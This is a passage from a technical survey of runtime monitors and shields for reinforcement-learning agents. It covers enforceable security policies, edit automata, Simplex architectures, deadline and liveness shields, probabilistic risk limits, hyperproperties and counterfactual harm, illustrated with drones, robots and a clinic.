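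Computer security had reached a similar limit before shields existed. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and the access controls of operating systems work in this way. Schneider, who had earlier defined liveness with Alpern, asked which policies such a monitor can enforce, and derived three conditions:

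- The policy must judge each execution by itself, because the monitor observes only one. Policies about information flow fail here, since they compare executions.
- If the policy rejects a finite execution, it must reject all continuations of it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a rejected execution run in the hope that later steps will repair it.
- If the policy rejects an infinite execution, it must already reject some finite beginning, because the monitor has to act after a finite time.

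A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so halting monitors can enforce at most safety properties.

In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can ensure that once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except serve that customer. But it cannot ensure that the seller serves the customer, because the seller may stop acting, and halting the seller then has no effect.

Halting monitors cannot enforce some safety properties, which is consistent with the theorem. One example is the policy that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because the seconds keep passing after the monitor halts the program. If the policy counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no further steps. Limited memory can also prevent enforcement, since a policy that requires a variable always to equal the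 sum of its earlier values needs a record that grows without bound. This memory limit doesn't affect shields for LTL, because every LTL safety formula has an automaton with finitely many states.

Schneider's monitors also combine easily, since several running at once enforce the conjunction of their policies. Shields can conflict, because an agent still has to act. At a fork in a corridor, one shield may block left and another right. Brorholt and colleagues therefore allow two strategies to be combined only if they share at least one action in every state.

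### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) show in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that Schneider's result depends on what the monitor can do, though security researchers often took it to cover program monitors in general. The paper requires monitors to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that the actions that reach the outside world always satisfy the policy. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any execution that already satisfies the policy. In the stricter version of transparency that the paper mainly analyzes, the monitor must output such an execution unchanged.

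A truncation automaton is a monitor that can only accept an action or halt the program. Under the strict definition of enforcement, truncation automata enforce exactly the "reasonable" safety properties. A safety property is reasonable if a program can check whether any finite execution satisfies it and if the empty execution, which has no actions, satisfies it.

An edit automaton can also suppress and insert actions. It can therefore simulate the program's actions while holding them back, then release them all once they form a sequence that satisfies the policy. For example, one liveness property requires any program that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. If the program reads a file, writes a file and then performs an audit, the automaton suppresses the read and the write until it receives the audit, then outputs all three in order. If the program never performs an audit, none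 of its actions take effect, and the empty execution satisfies the policy.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for all reasonable *infinite renewal properties*. An infinite execution satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes satisfy it. The automaton then keeps reaching points where it can release the actions it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

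Other liveness properties are not renewal properties. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It opens file 1, opens file 2, closes file 1, opens file 3, closes file 2, and so on. It eventually closes every file, but after the first step at least one file is always open. The whole execution satisfies the policy, but its only finite beginning that does so is the empty one. A monitor that releases actions only when they complete a compliant beginning would therefore never release any of this compliant program's actions. Ligatti and colleagues also find a small exception in which an automaton can enforce a property that is not a renewal property. If only one compliant continuation is left and the automaton can compute it, the automaton can carry it out itself.

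Edit automata do not help with the drone. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email and then wait for the reply, because the reply depends on the email actually being sent. The same problem arises with nearly everything a robot does. A monitor that held back the drone's motor commands until they completed a delivery would wait forever, since no delivery can happen until the motors turn. The audit example also works only if the empty execution counts as compliant. A drone that receives no commands still has a non-empty execution, and F delivered is false of it.

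### Actions that a monitor cannot prevent

Schneider's clock example shows that monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives an exact condition for when a property is enforceable. It divides actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by halting the system, and those the monitor can only observe, such as a clock tick.

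They compare two policies:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The monitor can enforce this by preventing logins until it has observed enough ticks.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops. The monitor cannot enforce this. After a request and three ticks the policy still holds, the next tick violates it, and the monitor cannot prevent the tick.

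Both policies are safety properties in the usual sense, but a login violates the first and a tick violates the second, the delivery policy. Basin and colleagues therefore use a narrower notion of safety, which requires every violating trace to have a finite prefix that has no compliant continuation and does not end in an only-observable action. The delivery policy fails this test because a delivery just before the violating tick could still have prevented the violation.

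Deciding whether a monitor can enforce a policy is PSPACE-complete when the policy is given by a finite automaton, which is as hard as deciding whether an LTL formula expresses a safety property. No algorithm can decide enforceability in general for policies given by context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures of unlimited depth.

### Where shields fit

A post-shield suppresses an unsafe action and inserts a safe one in the same time step, so it performs both operations of an edit automaton. It cannot delay actions until later, because the agent needs the next observation before it can choose again. A pre-shield is closer to a variant that Basin and colleagues mention, in which the system submits an action for approval and tries another if the monitor rejects it.

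Schneider considers monitors that notify a program of a violation and let it substitute another step. He argues that adding this option to halting would not enlarge the class of enforceable policies, and that requiring it in place of halting would shrink the class, because some executions that have complied so far cannot continue without a violation. A shield has to meet this stricter requirement of substituting an action instead of halting. A halting monitor can wait until the last step before a violation, but a shield for a drone in mid-air has to ensure several moves in advance that a safe action will be left. The shield therefore needs an environment model and a backward computation, while Schneider's monitor needs neither.

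Shields can enforce some deadlines that halting monitors cannot. Suppose delivery is an action the agent can complete in a single step. As the deadline in Basin and colleagues' example approaches, a post-shield can replace the agent's choice with delivery. A pre-shield can force delivery by removing every other action from the list, since a reinforcement-learning agent has to choose an action at each time step.

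| Mechanism | What it does with an unacceptable action | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Halting monitor | halts the program first | safety properties whose violations a controllable action always causes |
| Edit automaton | holds it back, and may release it later | mainly renewal properties that the empty execution satisfies |
| Pre-shield | leaves it off the list of options | safety properties that the agent can keep in the model, from its starting state |
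| Post-shield | replaces it in the same step | the same as a pre-shield |

Shields can make an agent act. In stay-or-go, a pre-shield could force the agent to go by removing "stay" at any step. It doesn't do so because liveness doesn't require the agent to go at any particular step.

### Taking over control

The main objection to this argument is that a shield can guarantee liveness properties. For example, a shield that lets the agent stay a hundred times and then makes it go guarantees F goal. More generally, a specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it against every environment behaviour that its assumptions allow. A shield can enforce any such specification by ignoring the agent and running that controller. On this view, the limit comes entirely from the decision to interfere as little as possible, not from enforcement at run time.

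Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's earlier report, *Edit Automata* (2003), makes the underlying point for monitors. It calls enforcement "conservative" if the monitor must be sound but need not be transparent. A monitor can conservatively enforce any property, for instance by producing the same compliant sequence of actions whatever the program does, though "often not in a useful manner". Under "precise" enforcement, the monitor must be sound and must pass each action of a compliant execution before it considers the next. *Edit Automata* describes this as the right standard for interactive programs that need a result from one action before they can continue. A shielded agent also needs such results.

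The stay-or-go example shows that no mechanism can precisely enforce F goal. For every k, the trace "stay k times, then go" satisfies F goal, so a precise mechanism has to pass it unchanged. It has to pass each stay without information about whether a go will follow. If the agent never goes, the mechanism therefore passes every stay, and the resulting trace violates F goal.

Designers can respond to this limit in three ways, each with a drawback. An edit automaton delays its decisions, which a robot cannot do. A shield that only keeps the goal reachable does not guarantee that the agent will reach it, unless the designer can assume something about the agent. A shield that takes over control is not transparent, because it overrides some agents that would have succeeded without help.

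The objection is therefore right that some runtime mechanisms can guarantee liveness. Schneider's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only monitors that halt the system. But a designer who gives up minimal interference loses some of the benefit of using a learned agent. Designers use one because they expect it to do the task better than any controller they could compute, and the more often a shield takes over, the more the system's performance depends on the computed controller.

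A shield that takes over must also decide how long to wait first, which a safety shield never has to do. The formula F goal doesn't specify whether to wait ten steps or ten thousand, and any limit excludes some agents that would have succeeded with more time. The designer has to base the limit on something else, such as a deadline or a penalty for each intervention.

A shield that enforces liveness also needs a larger model. If the shield may have to complete a drone's delivery itself, its model must include the destination, the route and everything in the environment that could block the way, whereas a shield that only prevents collisions can ignore the destination. The shield must also be able to complete the delivery under every behaviour the model allows, including the worst wind.

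## How shields can be extended to goals that must eventually be met

A shield that interferes as little as possible cannot guarantee that an agent ever reaches a goal. To address this, a designer can put a deadline on the goal, settle for keeping the goal reachable, rely on the agent to keep exploring, or let the shield push the agent towards the goal before intervention is strictly necessary.

### Choosing a deadline

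The standard construction applies to "delivered within k steps", though counting the steps makes the game up to k + 1 times larger.

The resulting shield depends on the rank of each state, which is the smallest number of steps within which the agent can force a delivery, whatever the modelled environment does. States in which the delivery has happened have rank 0. A state has rank at most i + 1 if some action there leads only to states of rank at most i. If the agent cannot force a delivery, the rank is infinite. With j steps left, the shield allows an action exactly when every possible outcome has rank at most j − 1. The agent's margin, the number of steps it can still waste, is j minus the current rank.

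Suppose the target is ten cells east of the start, there is no wind, and at each step the drone either hovers or moves one cell. The rank is then the distance to the target. Hovering uses up one step of margin, and moving away from the target uses up two.

| Deadline k | What the shield does |
|---|---|
| 9 | nothing, because the start is outside the winning region and no shield exists |
| 10 | dictates all ten moves |
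| 14 | lets the drone hover four times, or fly two cells the wrong way |
| 1,000 | blocks nothing until the drone has wasted about 990 steps |

If the deadline k is too small, the shield leaves the agent no freedom, or no shield exists. This can happen even when the deadline looks generous, because the rank counts the steps needed in the worst case. If wind can hold the drone in place, but never for two steps in a row, the rank of the starting state rises to 20. No shield can then guarantee a deadline of 15, although in light wind the drone would nearly always meet it.

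If k is too large, the guarantee is of little use. A drone that delivers at step 1,000 still satisfies the rule, and an agent with no incentive to deliver will wait until then, because the shield takes over for the last ten moves. The larger counter also increases the computation needed to solve the game.

A finite rank is always smaller than the number of states in the model, so if setting k to that number produces no shield, no larger k will either.

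### Deadlines for physical systems

Many physical systems have continuous states, which a finite game cannot list. Engineers often protect such systems with a Simplex architecture, which is related to a shield but uses two controllers. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. If it is about to take the system out of the "recoverable region", a switching logic transfers control to a simple baseline controller. The recoverable region consists of states from which engineers have proved that the baseline controller satisfies the rule. It is usually smaller than the winning region, because a different controller might satisfy the rule from more states.

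According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the switching logic checks only one update period ahead, so it cannot detect the violation of a goal with an unbounded horizon. The rover in the paper's example must therefore visit its list of targets within a fixed amount of time.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, automate the construction for rules that require a response within a time limit. They know of no earlier Simplex work that went beyond invariants, which overlooks the rover. They write their rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which resembles LTL but describes real-valued quantities in continuous time and puts time bounds on its operators. Their introductory example has two water tanks joined by a pipe. The controller sets the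 flow into the left tank, and the right tank drains constantly. One rule caps both levels at 0.8 metres. The other is

G(x₂ ≤ 0.12 → F[0,30] (x₂ ≥ 0.3)),

which means that whenever the level x₂ in the right tank is at or below 0.12 metres, it must reach at least 0.3 metres within 30 time units. A controller that never adds water cannot overfill the tanks, but it will break this second rule, so the baseline controller has to take over at some point. Maderbacher and colleagues included such a controller among the three they tested, each for 500 control cycles.

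The method turns the rule into an automaton with a clock and an error state, which the automaton enters if time runs out. It then computes every state that the baseline controller can reach from a chosen range of starting levels. If this set stops growing without including the error state, the baseline controller will always satisfy both rules, and the set becomes the first recoverable region.

The guarantee covers any advanced controller, but it is hard to prove. The tool can only over-approximate the reachable states, and the errors add up, so it may fail to confirm that the set has stopped growing. The region may also be too small, causing unnecessary switches between controllers. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these switches by enlarging the region while the system runs. When the advanced controller is about to take the system to a state outside the region, the tool tries to prove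 that the baseline controller could successfully take over from there, and adds the state if the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the extended version in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025) searches for a finite sequence of commands that leads back into the region.

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce STL deadlines on a robot that is still learning, even when its targets move along unknown paths. Their tool is the control barrier function, a function of the state that a controller must keep at or above zero. Theirs also depends on time and amounts to a continuous version of the margin. For a single target, it is

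b = t − (d + v·t) / (u − w),

where t is the time left, d the distance to the target, v the target's top speed, u the robot's top speed and w the strongest disturbance. Suppose 90 seconds are left and the target is 20 metres away. If the target moves at up to 0.1 metres per second, the robot at up to 1, and the disturbance reaches 0.2, the robot may have to cover 29 metres at 0.8 metres per second. That takes about 36 seconds, which leaves a margin of 54. For a sequence of targets, the formula also includes the worst-case distances between them.

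At every step, an optimizer corrects the agent's chosen velocity by the smallest amount that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast. The permitted rate is proportional to the margin, so corrections can begin while there is still time to spare. A shield computed from a game intervenes only when an action would use up more margin than is left.

In one simulated task, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it satisfied the rule in 99.56 percent of cases during learning. A harder task added two randomly moving targets, each with its own time window, and the rate fell to 95.2 percent. In both tasks, the robot earned less reward than an unconstrained robot because it had to keep leaving the rewarding area.

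Yüksel and colleagues explain that the violations were mainly late arrivals. When the robot's top speed makes the constraint impossible to meet, the optimizer relaxes it by an amount ε. They prove that the delay is at most proportional to ε. But the optimization determines ε, so a designer can't use the theorem to predict how late the robot could be. They also assume that the robot can set its velocity in any direction at once, which a car cannot do. The method handles richer tasks than a finite game can, but its guarantee is weaker than a shield's.

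### Keeping the goal reachable

When no particular deadline is justified, the designer can have the shield block only dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer guarantee reaching the goal.

Suppose a drone's battery holds 12 units of charge and every step uses one, even hovering. The charger is at cell 0 and the target is at cell 9. A full battery is enough for the whole trip, so delivery remains possible as long as the drone can reach either the charger or the target. At cell 4 with four units left, the drone can just get back to the charger. If it flies east to cell 5, it will have three units left, too few to reach either one. If it hovers at cell 4, it will also have three units left, which is again too few. The shield therefore blocks both actions and allows only the flight back.

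Keeping the target reachable is a stricter rule than "never run out of charge away from the charger". If the battery held only eight units, a drone could obey the weaker rule forever by staying near the charger, but it could never reach the target from there. No shield could keep the target reachable for a drone that starts at the charger, so the designer would learn of the problem before the first flight.

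Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, compute such shields from specifications in a fragment of LTL called Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). A GR(1) formula is an implication from assumptions about the environment to guarantees by the agent:

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ G F J₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Jₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ G F K₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Kₙ)

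Each side has three kinds of condition. The θ parts describe the starting state. The ρ parts restrict what may happen from one step to the next. The J and K parts are conditions on single states that must hold infinitely often. For the drone, the assumptions could be that it starts with a full battery, that the wind never moves it by more than one cell, and that the air is calm infinitely often. The guarantees could be that it starts at the charger, never collides, and visits the target infinitely often.

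Many other goals fit this form once the designer adds memory. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" becomes G F ¬pending, where "pending" is true from a request until its answer. The restricted form allows an algorithm to solve the game in time polynomial in the number of game states, whereas synthesis for general LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Suppose a gust can hold the drone in the last cell before the target for any number of steps. No deadline for reaching the target is then realizable, because the gust may last longer. But GR(1) specifications can include the assumption that the air is calm infinitely often, and under that assumption a drone that keeps trying will eventually reach the target. Fairness assumptions like this one can therefore make a liveness goal realizable, even though they don't help establish safety.

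The shield of Georgescu and colleagues allows exactly the actions that keep the play inside the winning region of the GR(1) game. By their Proposition 2, if the specification is realizable and the environment satisfies the assumptions, the shield always allows at least one action, the agent follows the step-by-step rules, and the shield overrides the agent only to keep it in the winning region. From every state the agent visits, some strategy still achieves the liveness goals, although liveness is "strictly not enforced".

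In the stay-or-go example, such a shield does nothing at all, since neither action ever leaves the winning region. For the drone, the designer pays for a model that includes the target and the route without getting a guarantee of delivery. What the shield does provide is that no mistake by the agent is final, as long as the environment keeps to the assumptions. (Most of the paper concerns how to repair the specification when the environment breaks them.)

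### Agents that keep exploring

Könighofer and colleagues point out that blocking dead ends can be enough to ensure a liveness property if the agent follows an ε-greedy strategy. Such an agent takes the action it currently rates best with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks an allowed action at random.

The argument requires a finite model in which the agent can force the goal from every state the shield lets it enter, without relying on a fairness assumption. Every such state then has a rank of at most some number n. The agent must also give every allowed action a probability of at least p > 0 at every step. Whatever the environment does, the agent then has a probability of at least pⁿ of reaching the goal within the next n steps, because it may happen to choose a rank-lowering action each time. The probability that it misses the goal in m successive runs of n steps is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ,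 which tends to zero as m grows, so the agent reaches the goal with probability one.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a filter can guarantee F goal only by imposing a deadline, because that result concerns guarantees that hold on every trace. An exploring agent could stay forever, but the probability that it does is zero.

In stay-or-go, suppose the agent prefers to stay and ε is 0.1. Half of its random choices are "go", so it goes with probability 0.05 at each step. It leaves after 20 steps on average, and the chance that it is still there after 100 steps is about 0.6 percent.

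Distant goals can take too long to reach. If a drone has four actions to choose from and the target is ten moves away, each in a direction it doesn't prefer, it makes each right move with probability 0.025. The chance of making ten in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁶. The drone will eventually reach the target with probability one, but this may take longer than its motors last.

Designers commonly reduce ε as training proceeds, which can easily violate the condition that exploration never fades. If ε is 1/t at step t, the agent in stay-or-go still eventually goes with probability one. If ε is 1/t², the chances of going add up to a finite number, and the agent stays forever with probability about 0.36.

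After training, designers often switch exploration off. A deterministic policy then always takes the same action in a given state. If staying earned more reward in training, the trained agent stays forever. More generally, if such a policy enters a loop that avoids the goal and nothing in the environment disturbs it, it never leaves the loop. The shield doesn't break the loop, because the goal can still be reached from every state in it.

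A designer could keep some randomness in the deployed policy, but the random moves would serve no purpose most of the time. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examine this option in *Follow the STARs* for goals the agent has to reach again and again. They note that if every state can be reached from every other, any policy that gives all actions a positive probability satisfies such a goal with probability one, even without a shield. In practice, though, the agent reaches the goal extremely rarely. More randomness doesn't solve this, because it makes the agent explore the whole state space more, rather than the way to the goal in particular.

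### When to step in

One way to decide when a shield should start steering the agent towards the goal is to use penalties. According to Könighofer and colleagues, *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers through Quantitative Games* (Avni, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) assigns penalties both to violations of the property and to the shield's own interference. The shield then balances the two, so the designer doesn't set a time limit directly.

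In the stay-or-go example, penalties for delay and for overriding the agent can determine how long the shield should wait. Suppose each step of delay adds a penalty of 1 and an override adds 20. If the shield overrides the agent after 20 stays, its total penalty is never more than twice what it would have been with full knowledge of the agent's plans. If the agent goes earlier, the shield incurs only the penalty for the delay. Otherwise, it incurs 20 for the delay and 20 for the override, when an immediate override would have added only 20. The 20-step limit follows from the ratio of the two penalties, which the designer still has to choose.

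Anand and colleagues instead steer the agent toward its goal gradually. Their shields, called STARs, work for all ω-regular properties, which include everything LTL can express. STARs are post-shields that change the probabilities with which a trained policy picks its actions. They start from a strategy template, as described in the previous section. A template can contain forbidden moves, moves that may occur only finitely often, and "live groups", which are sets of moves from which the agent must keep choosing if it keeps returning to the states where those moves start. STARs add counters so that the shield can act on the last two conditions, even though no single move violates them.

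Let μ(a) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in the current state. The shield first computes a new weight for each action:

- 0, if a is forbidden;
- μ(a) − γ·c, if a may occur only finitely often, where c is the number of times the agent has taken it;
- μ(a) + γ·c, if a belongs to a live group, where c is the number of visits to the group's starting states since the agent last took one of the group's moves;
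- μ(a) otherwise.

The shield then rescales the weights into probabilities, removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales those that remain. The enforcement parameter γ (unrelated to the discount factor) sets how fast the pressure builds.

In stay-or-go, "go" forms a live group. Suppose the policy stays with probability 0.9, γ is 0.1 and θ is 0.05. After n stays, the shielded agent stays with probability 0.9/(1 + 0.1n). It has about a 1 percent chance of still being in *start* after ten steps, compared with 35 percent for the unshielded agent. After 170 stays, the probability of staying falls to the threshold θ, and the shield removes the option. The shield therefore contains a deadline. Any filter that guarantees the goal on every trace of a finite model must have one. With γ at 0.01, the deadline would be 1,700 stays.

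The correctness theorem assumes that the policy gives every available action a positive probability, that γ is greater than zero, and that the run starts in the winning region. A designer can make a deterministic policy meet the first condition by adding a small probability to every action. Under these assumptions, every shielded run satisfies the property if the template models chance events as an opponent's choices, or does so with probability one if the template models them as random.

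STARs don't meet the strict standard of minimal interference, because they interfere even with agents that would have reached the goal unaided. Anand and colleagues prove that STARs meet a weaker standard. For any length l and any tolerance, the designer can choose γ and θ so that every history of length l that could still lead to success remains at least as probable as before, within that tolerance. The interference can therefore be as small as desired over any fixed period, but a smaller γ also makes the deadline later.

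They also prove that an agent can earn almost as much reward with the shield as without it, under certain conditions. For discounted reward, it is enough that the agent can satisfy the property from every state. A small γ then postpones the goal until later rewards hardly affect the total. For average reward over an infinite run, every state must also be reachable from every other. Stay-or-go violates this condition because the agent can never return from the goal state. If staying earns 1 per step and the goal state earns nothing, going to the goal lowers the average reward from 1 to 0, however long the agent waits first.

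The first result is easy to achieve. Anand and colleagues remark that in the discounted case, one could start with a very low γ and raise it later. Such a shield would score well on both reward and correctness because it lets the agent put off the goal.

Anand and colleagues tested the harder case of average reward on FactoryBot, a set of 383 randomly generated grids, 5 to 13 cells wide, with walls. The robot's policy maximized average reward without regard to the goal, a region the robot had to visit again and again. The goal was far from the rewarding cells in 189 grids and close to them in 194. In each grid, they ran the robot for 100,000 steps and recorded its average reward and how often it visited the goal. They compared STARs with a policy that only had some extra randomness.

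At a similar average reward, the robot with STARs visited the goal much more often than the randomized one, whose rate of visits stayed very low. Raising γ brought more visits and less reward. Both effects were stronger on the grids with distant goals, since each visit there took the robot away from its rewards for longer. The experiment supports the claim that γ controls the trade-off between visits and reward, but the randomized policy was a weak baseline. Anand and colleagues could not compare STARs with Avni's method, because its tool was not accessible. They note that Avni's shield has a fixed enforcement parameter, whereas with STARs an operator can raise γ while the robot runs, for example when its battery is low, or add a new goal, provided that the robot is in a state from which all the goals can still be met together.

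STARs also require the transition graph, which shows which states can follow each action, but not the probabilities. A safety shield can use a conservative model that includes outcomes that cannot happen, because these can only make the shield stricter. When the agent should reach a goal with probability one, however, such outcomes can make the shield accept behavior that never reaches it. For example, if the model wrongly includes a chance that pushing a jammed door opens it, then pushing forever counts as a way through. Anand and colleagues write that liveness calls for models that omit possible outcomes instead of adding impossible ones, and they leave such models to future work.

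Even with a perfect graph, the guarantee that every run satisfies the property puts only a loose bound on when the goal is met. In stay-or-go, the deadline was the number of stays it took to force a single move. When the goal is n moves away, an agent may undo its progress after each forced move, and the worst-case bound in the proof grows like Kⁿ, where K = (1/θ − 1)/γ. With the values used above, K is 190, and for a goal ten moves away Kⁿ is about 6 × 10²². Typical runs in the experiments are far quicker, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. By contrast, the STL method of Yüksel and colleagues works towards a stated deadline in continuous space and usually meets it, but it missed the deadline a few percent of the time in its harder test.

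## Probabilities, comparisons between runs, and norms with exceptions

Each trace, taken alone, either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. Many ordinary requirements don't have this form. A limit on crash risk concerns how often crashes happen across many runs. A ban on discrimination requires comparing how different people fare. Laws usually have exceptions and often specify what someone must do after breaking them. Designers can approximate many of these requirements by adding variables to the environment model, but the resulting formula is usually stricter than the original requirement or relies on a further model that nobody can fully check.

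### Limits on risk

A drone that shares its airspace with other aircraft may be unable to rule out a collision, so its designers may instead require that it crash with probability at most 0.1. No single trace satisfies or violates this limit, because a trace either contains a crash or doesn't. The set of possible traces isn't enough to check the limit either, because a policy that takes a risky action one time in ten can produce the same traces as one that takes it nine times in ten, only with different frequencies.

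Könighofer and colleagues usually apply such limits to a fixed number of steps. If a small risk recurs at every step of an endless run, a crash eventually happens with probability one, so a limit on the whole run would be almost as strict as an absolute ban.

They illustrate the difficulty with a task of four steps. At each step the agent chooses action A or action B, and the probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps must not exceed 0.1. Any policy that takes B at most once meets the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that A is harmless and B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The agent has taken B once and nothing bad has happened. The shield could now follow one of three rules:

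- Allow B, because the agent can still keep the remaining risk to 0.1 by taking A afterwards.
- Allow B only if the agent has not taken it before.
- Never allow B.

Könighofer and colleagues choose to allow B, because a shield for absolute safety also allows any action after which the agent can still meet the specification. But the shield repeats the same calculation at every step and allows B each time. An agent that always takes B reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, more than three times the limit.

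Allowing B only once would keep the risk within the limit. Könighofer and colleagues object that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they block actions because of earlier risks that caused no harm. Never allowing B works in this example, but in a task where every action carries some risk, the same approach could block every action even though safe policies exist.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) compares each action with the safest one available, so that the shield does not block them all. The risk of an action is the probability of ever reaching a bad state if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk in that state. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

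This comparison doesn't limit the total risk. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it chooses between a harmless action and one with a risk of 0.1, and in the third, a risk of 0.1 is unavoidable. The lowest achievable total risk is 0.1, and one risky choice raises the total to 0.19. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both risky choices, and taking both raises the total to 0.271. A limit of 0.2 on the total would allow either risky choice, but not both.

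A designer can keep the total risk within the limit by adding a variable, `spent`, to the model that sums the risks of the actions taken so far. The rule G(`spent` ≤ 0.1) is an ordinary safety property, so a standard shield can enforce it. The formula doesn't mention the crash, but it limits the probability of a crash to 0.1 because this probability cannot exceed the average value of `spent`. In the four-step task, the rule allows B once.

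The rule is stricter than the original limit. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start, takes B twice if it lands heads, and never takes B if it lands tails. Its probability of reaching a bad state is half of 0.19, or 0.095, which is within the limit, but the rule still blocks the second B.

### Why no probabilistic shield is both safe and fully permissive

When safety must be absolute, the classical shield makes every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. But Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield does both.

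In their example, the agent moves to state 1 or state 2, each with probability 0.5. Each state offers a harmless action and an action that always leads to a bad state. The probability of reaching a bad state may be at most 0.5, so a safe agent may plan to take the harmful action in one of the two states, but not in both.

Suppose the agent is in state 1 and picks the harmful action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with a safe agent that would have acted harmlessly in state 2. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the harmful action in state 2 to stay within the limit, which interferes with a safe agent that acts harmfully only in state 2. The right decision in state 1 depends on what the agent would do in state 2, but the two states never occur in the same run, so a record of the current run can't contain this information.

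Heck and colleagues therefore study shields that give up part of the combination. An optimistic shield adds up risk as if the agent had acted as safely as possible on every branch that did not occur. A pessimistic shield does the same as if the agent had acted as dangerously as possible on those branches. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing anything more would make it unsafe. These shields behave as follows in the two-state example.

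| Shield | Harmful actions it allows | Highest probability of a bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | none | 0 |
| Optimistic | both | 1 |
| Pessimistic | none | 0 |
| Saturated | for instance, the one in state 1 but not the one in state 2 | 0.5 |

Another saturated shield allows the harmful action only in state 2, and others limit how often the agent may take it in each state. None of them is more permissive than the rest, and the formula "at most 0.5" doesn't determine which safe agents the shield should interfere with, so the designer has to choose.

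Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. They approximate one by starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then going through a log of the agent's choices and allowing each one that keeps the worst-case risk within the limit. The order matters because an early addition can raise the risk so much that adding a more useful choice later would exceed the limit.

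The shield can also grow while the agent operates, but only between episodes. If it grew at every step, an agent in state 1 could propose the harmful action and get it allowed, because the shield had not yet allowed anything in state 2. In another run from the same starting point, the agent could get the harmful action allowed in state 2. The agent would then end in a bad state every time, even though each version of the shield was safe.

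In one simulated delivery task, a drone that ignored safety crashed with probability 0.24. With a limit of 0.2 on the crash probability, the classical shield prevented all crashes but allowed only 21 percent of the drone's choices. A shield built from logs allowed 66 percent with a crash probability of 0.2, and one built during operation allowed 54 percent with a probability of 0.16. With a limit of 0.01, all three allowed between 20 and 22 percent. So the shields built from logs or during operation are useful when the limit allows substantial risk, but add little when it is very strict.

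They also need more memory and computing time. In the same task, the shield built during operation used about 430 megabytes of additional memory, compared with less than 2 for the classical one, and handled about 700 decisions per second instead of 2,700. These speeds are still adequate for many robots. The need for correct probabilities is harder to meet. A classical shield needs only a list of possible outcomes, which can include some that never occur, whereas the proofs of Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows how likely each outcome is.

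### Requirements that compare runs

Schneider's information-flow policies, which halting monitors cannot enforce, belong to a wider class called hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of traces a system can produce, whereas a property in the earlier sense is a set of allowed traces.

Suppose a clinic's software knows whether a patient's test was positive, and sends the patient's employer one of two messages, M or N. The message must not reveal the result. A system that always sends M meets this requirement, and so does a system that always sends N. A trace property that permits both systems must permit every combination of result and message, so it also permits a system that reveals the result by sending M after a positive test and N after a negative one. Therefore, no LTL formula can express the requirement.

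The clinic can impose the stricter rule "always send M", which is a safety property. Alternatively, engineers can build a model that contains two copies of the system, one with a positive result and one with a negative result, and require the two messages to match at every step. A single trace of the combined model then describes two runs of the original system, so an LTL formula can compare them. This works well for checking a program in advance. At run time, a shield observes only the actual run, so it would have to run a second copy of the agent to make the comparison.

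### Harm compared with what would have happened

Whether an action harmed someone often depends on what would have happened otherwise. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) consider a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Under either treatment, 80 percent of patients survive.

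The treatments differ in who dies. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would also have died without it. Of the patients whom treatment 2 kills, half would have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action a in context x with outcome y as

h = Σ P(Yₐ′ = y′ | a, x, y) · max(0, U(a′, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)),

where a′ is a default action, Yₐ′ is the outcome it would have produced, the sum runs over the possible values y′ of that outcome, and U measures how well off the person is. The maximum with zero ensures that only losses count. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

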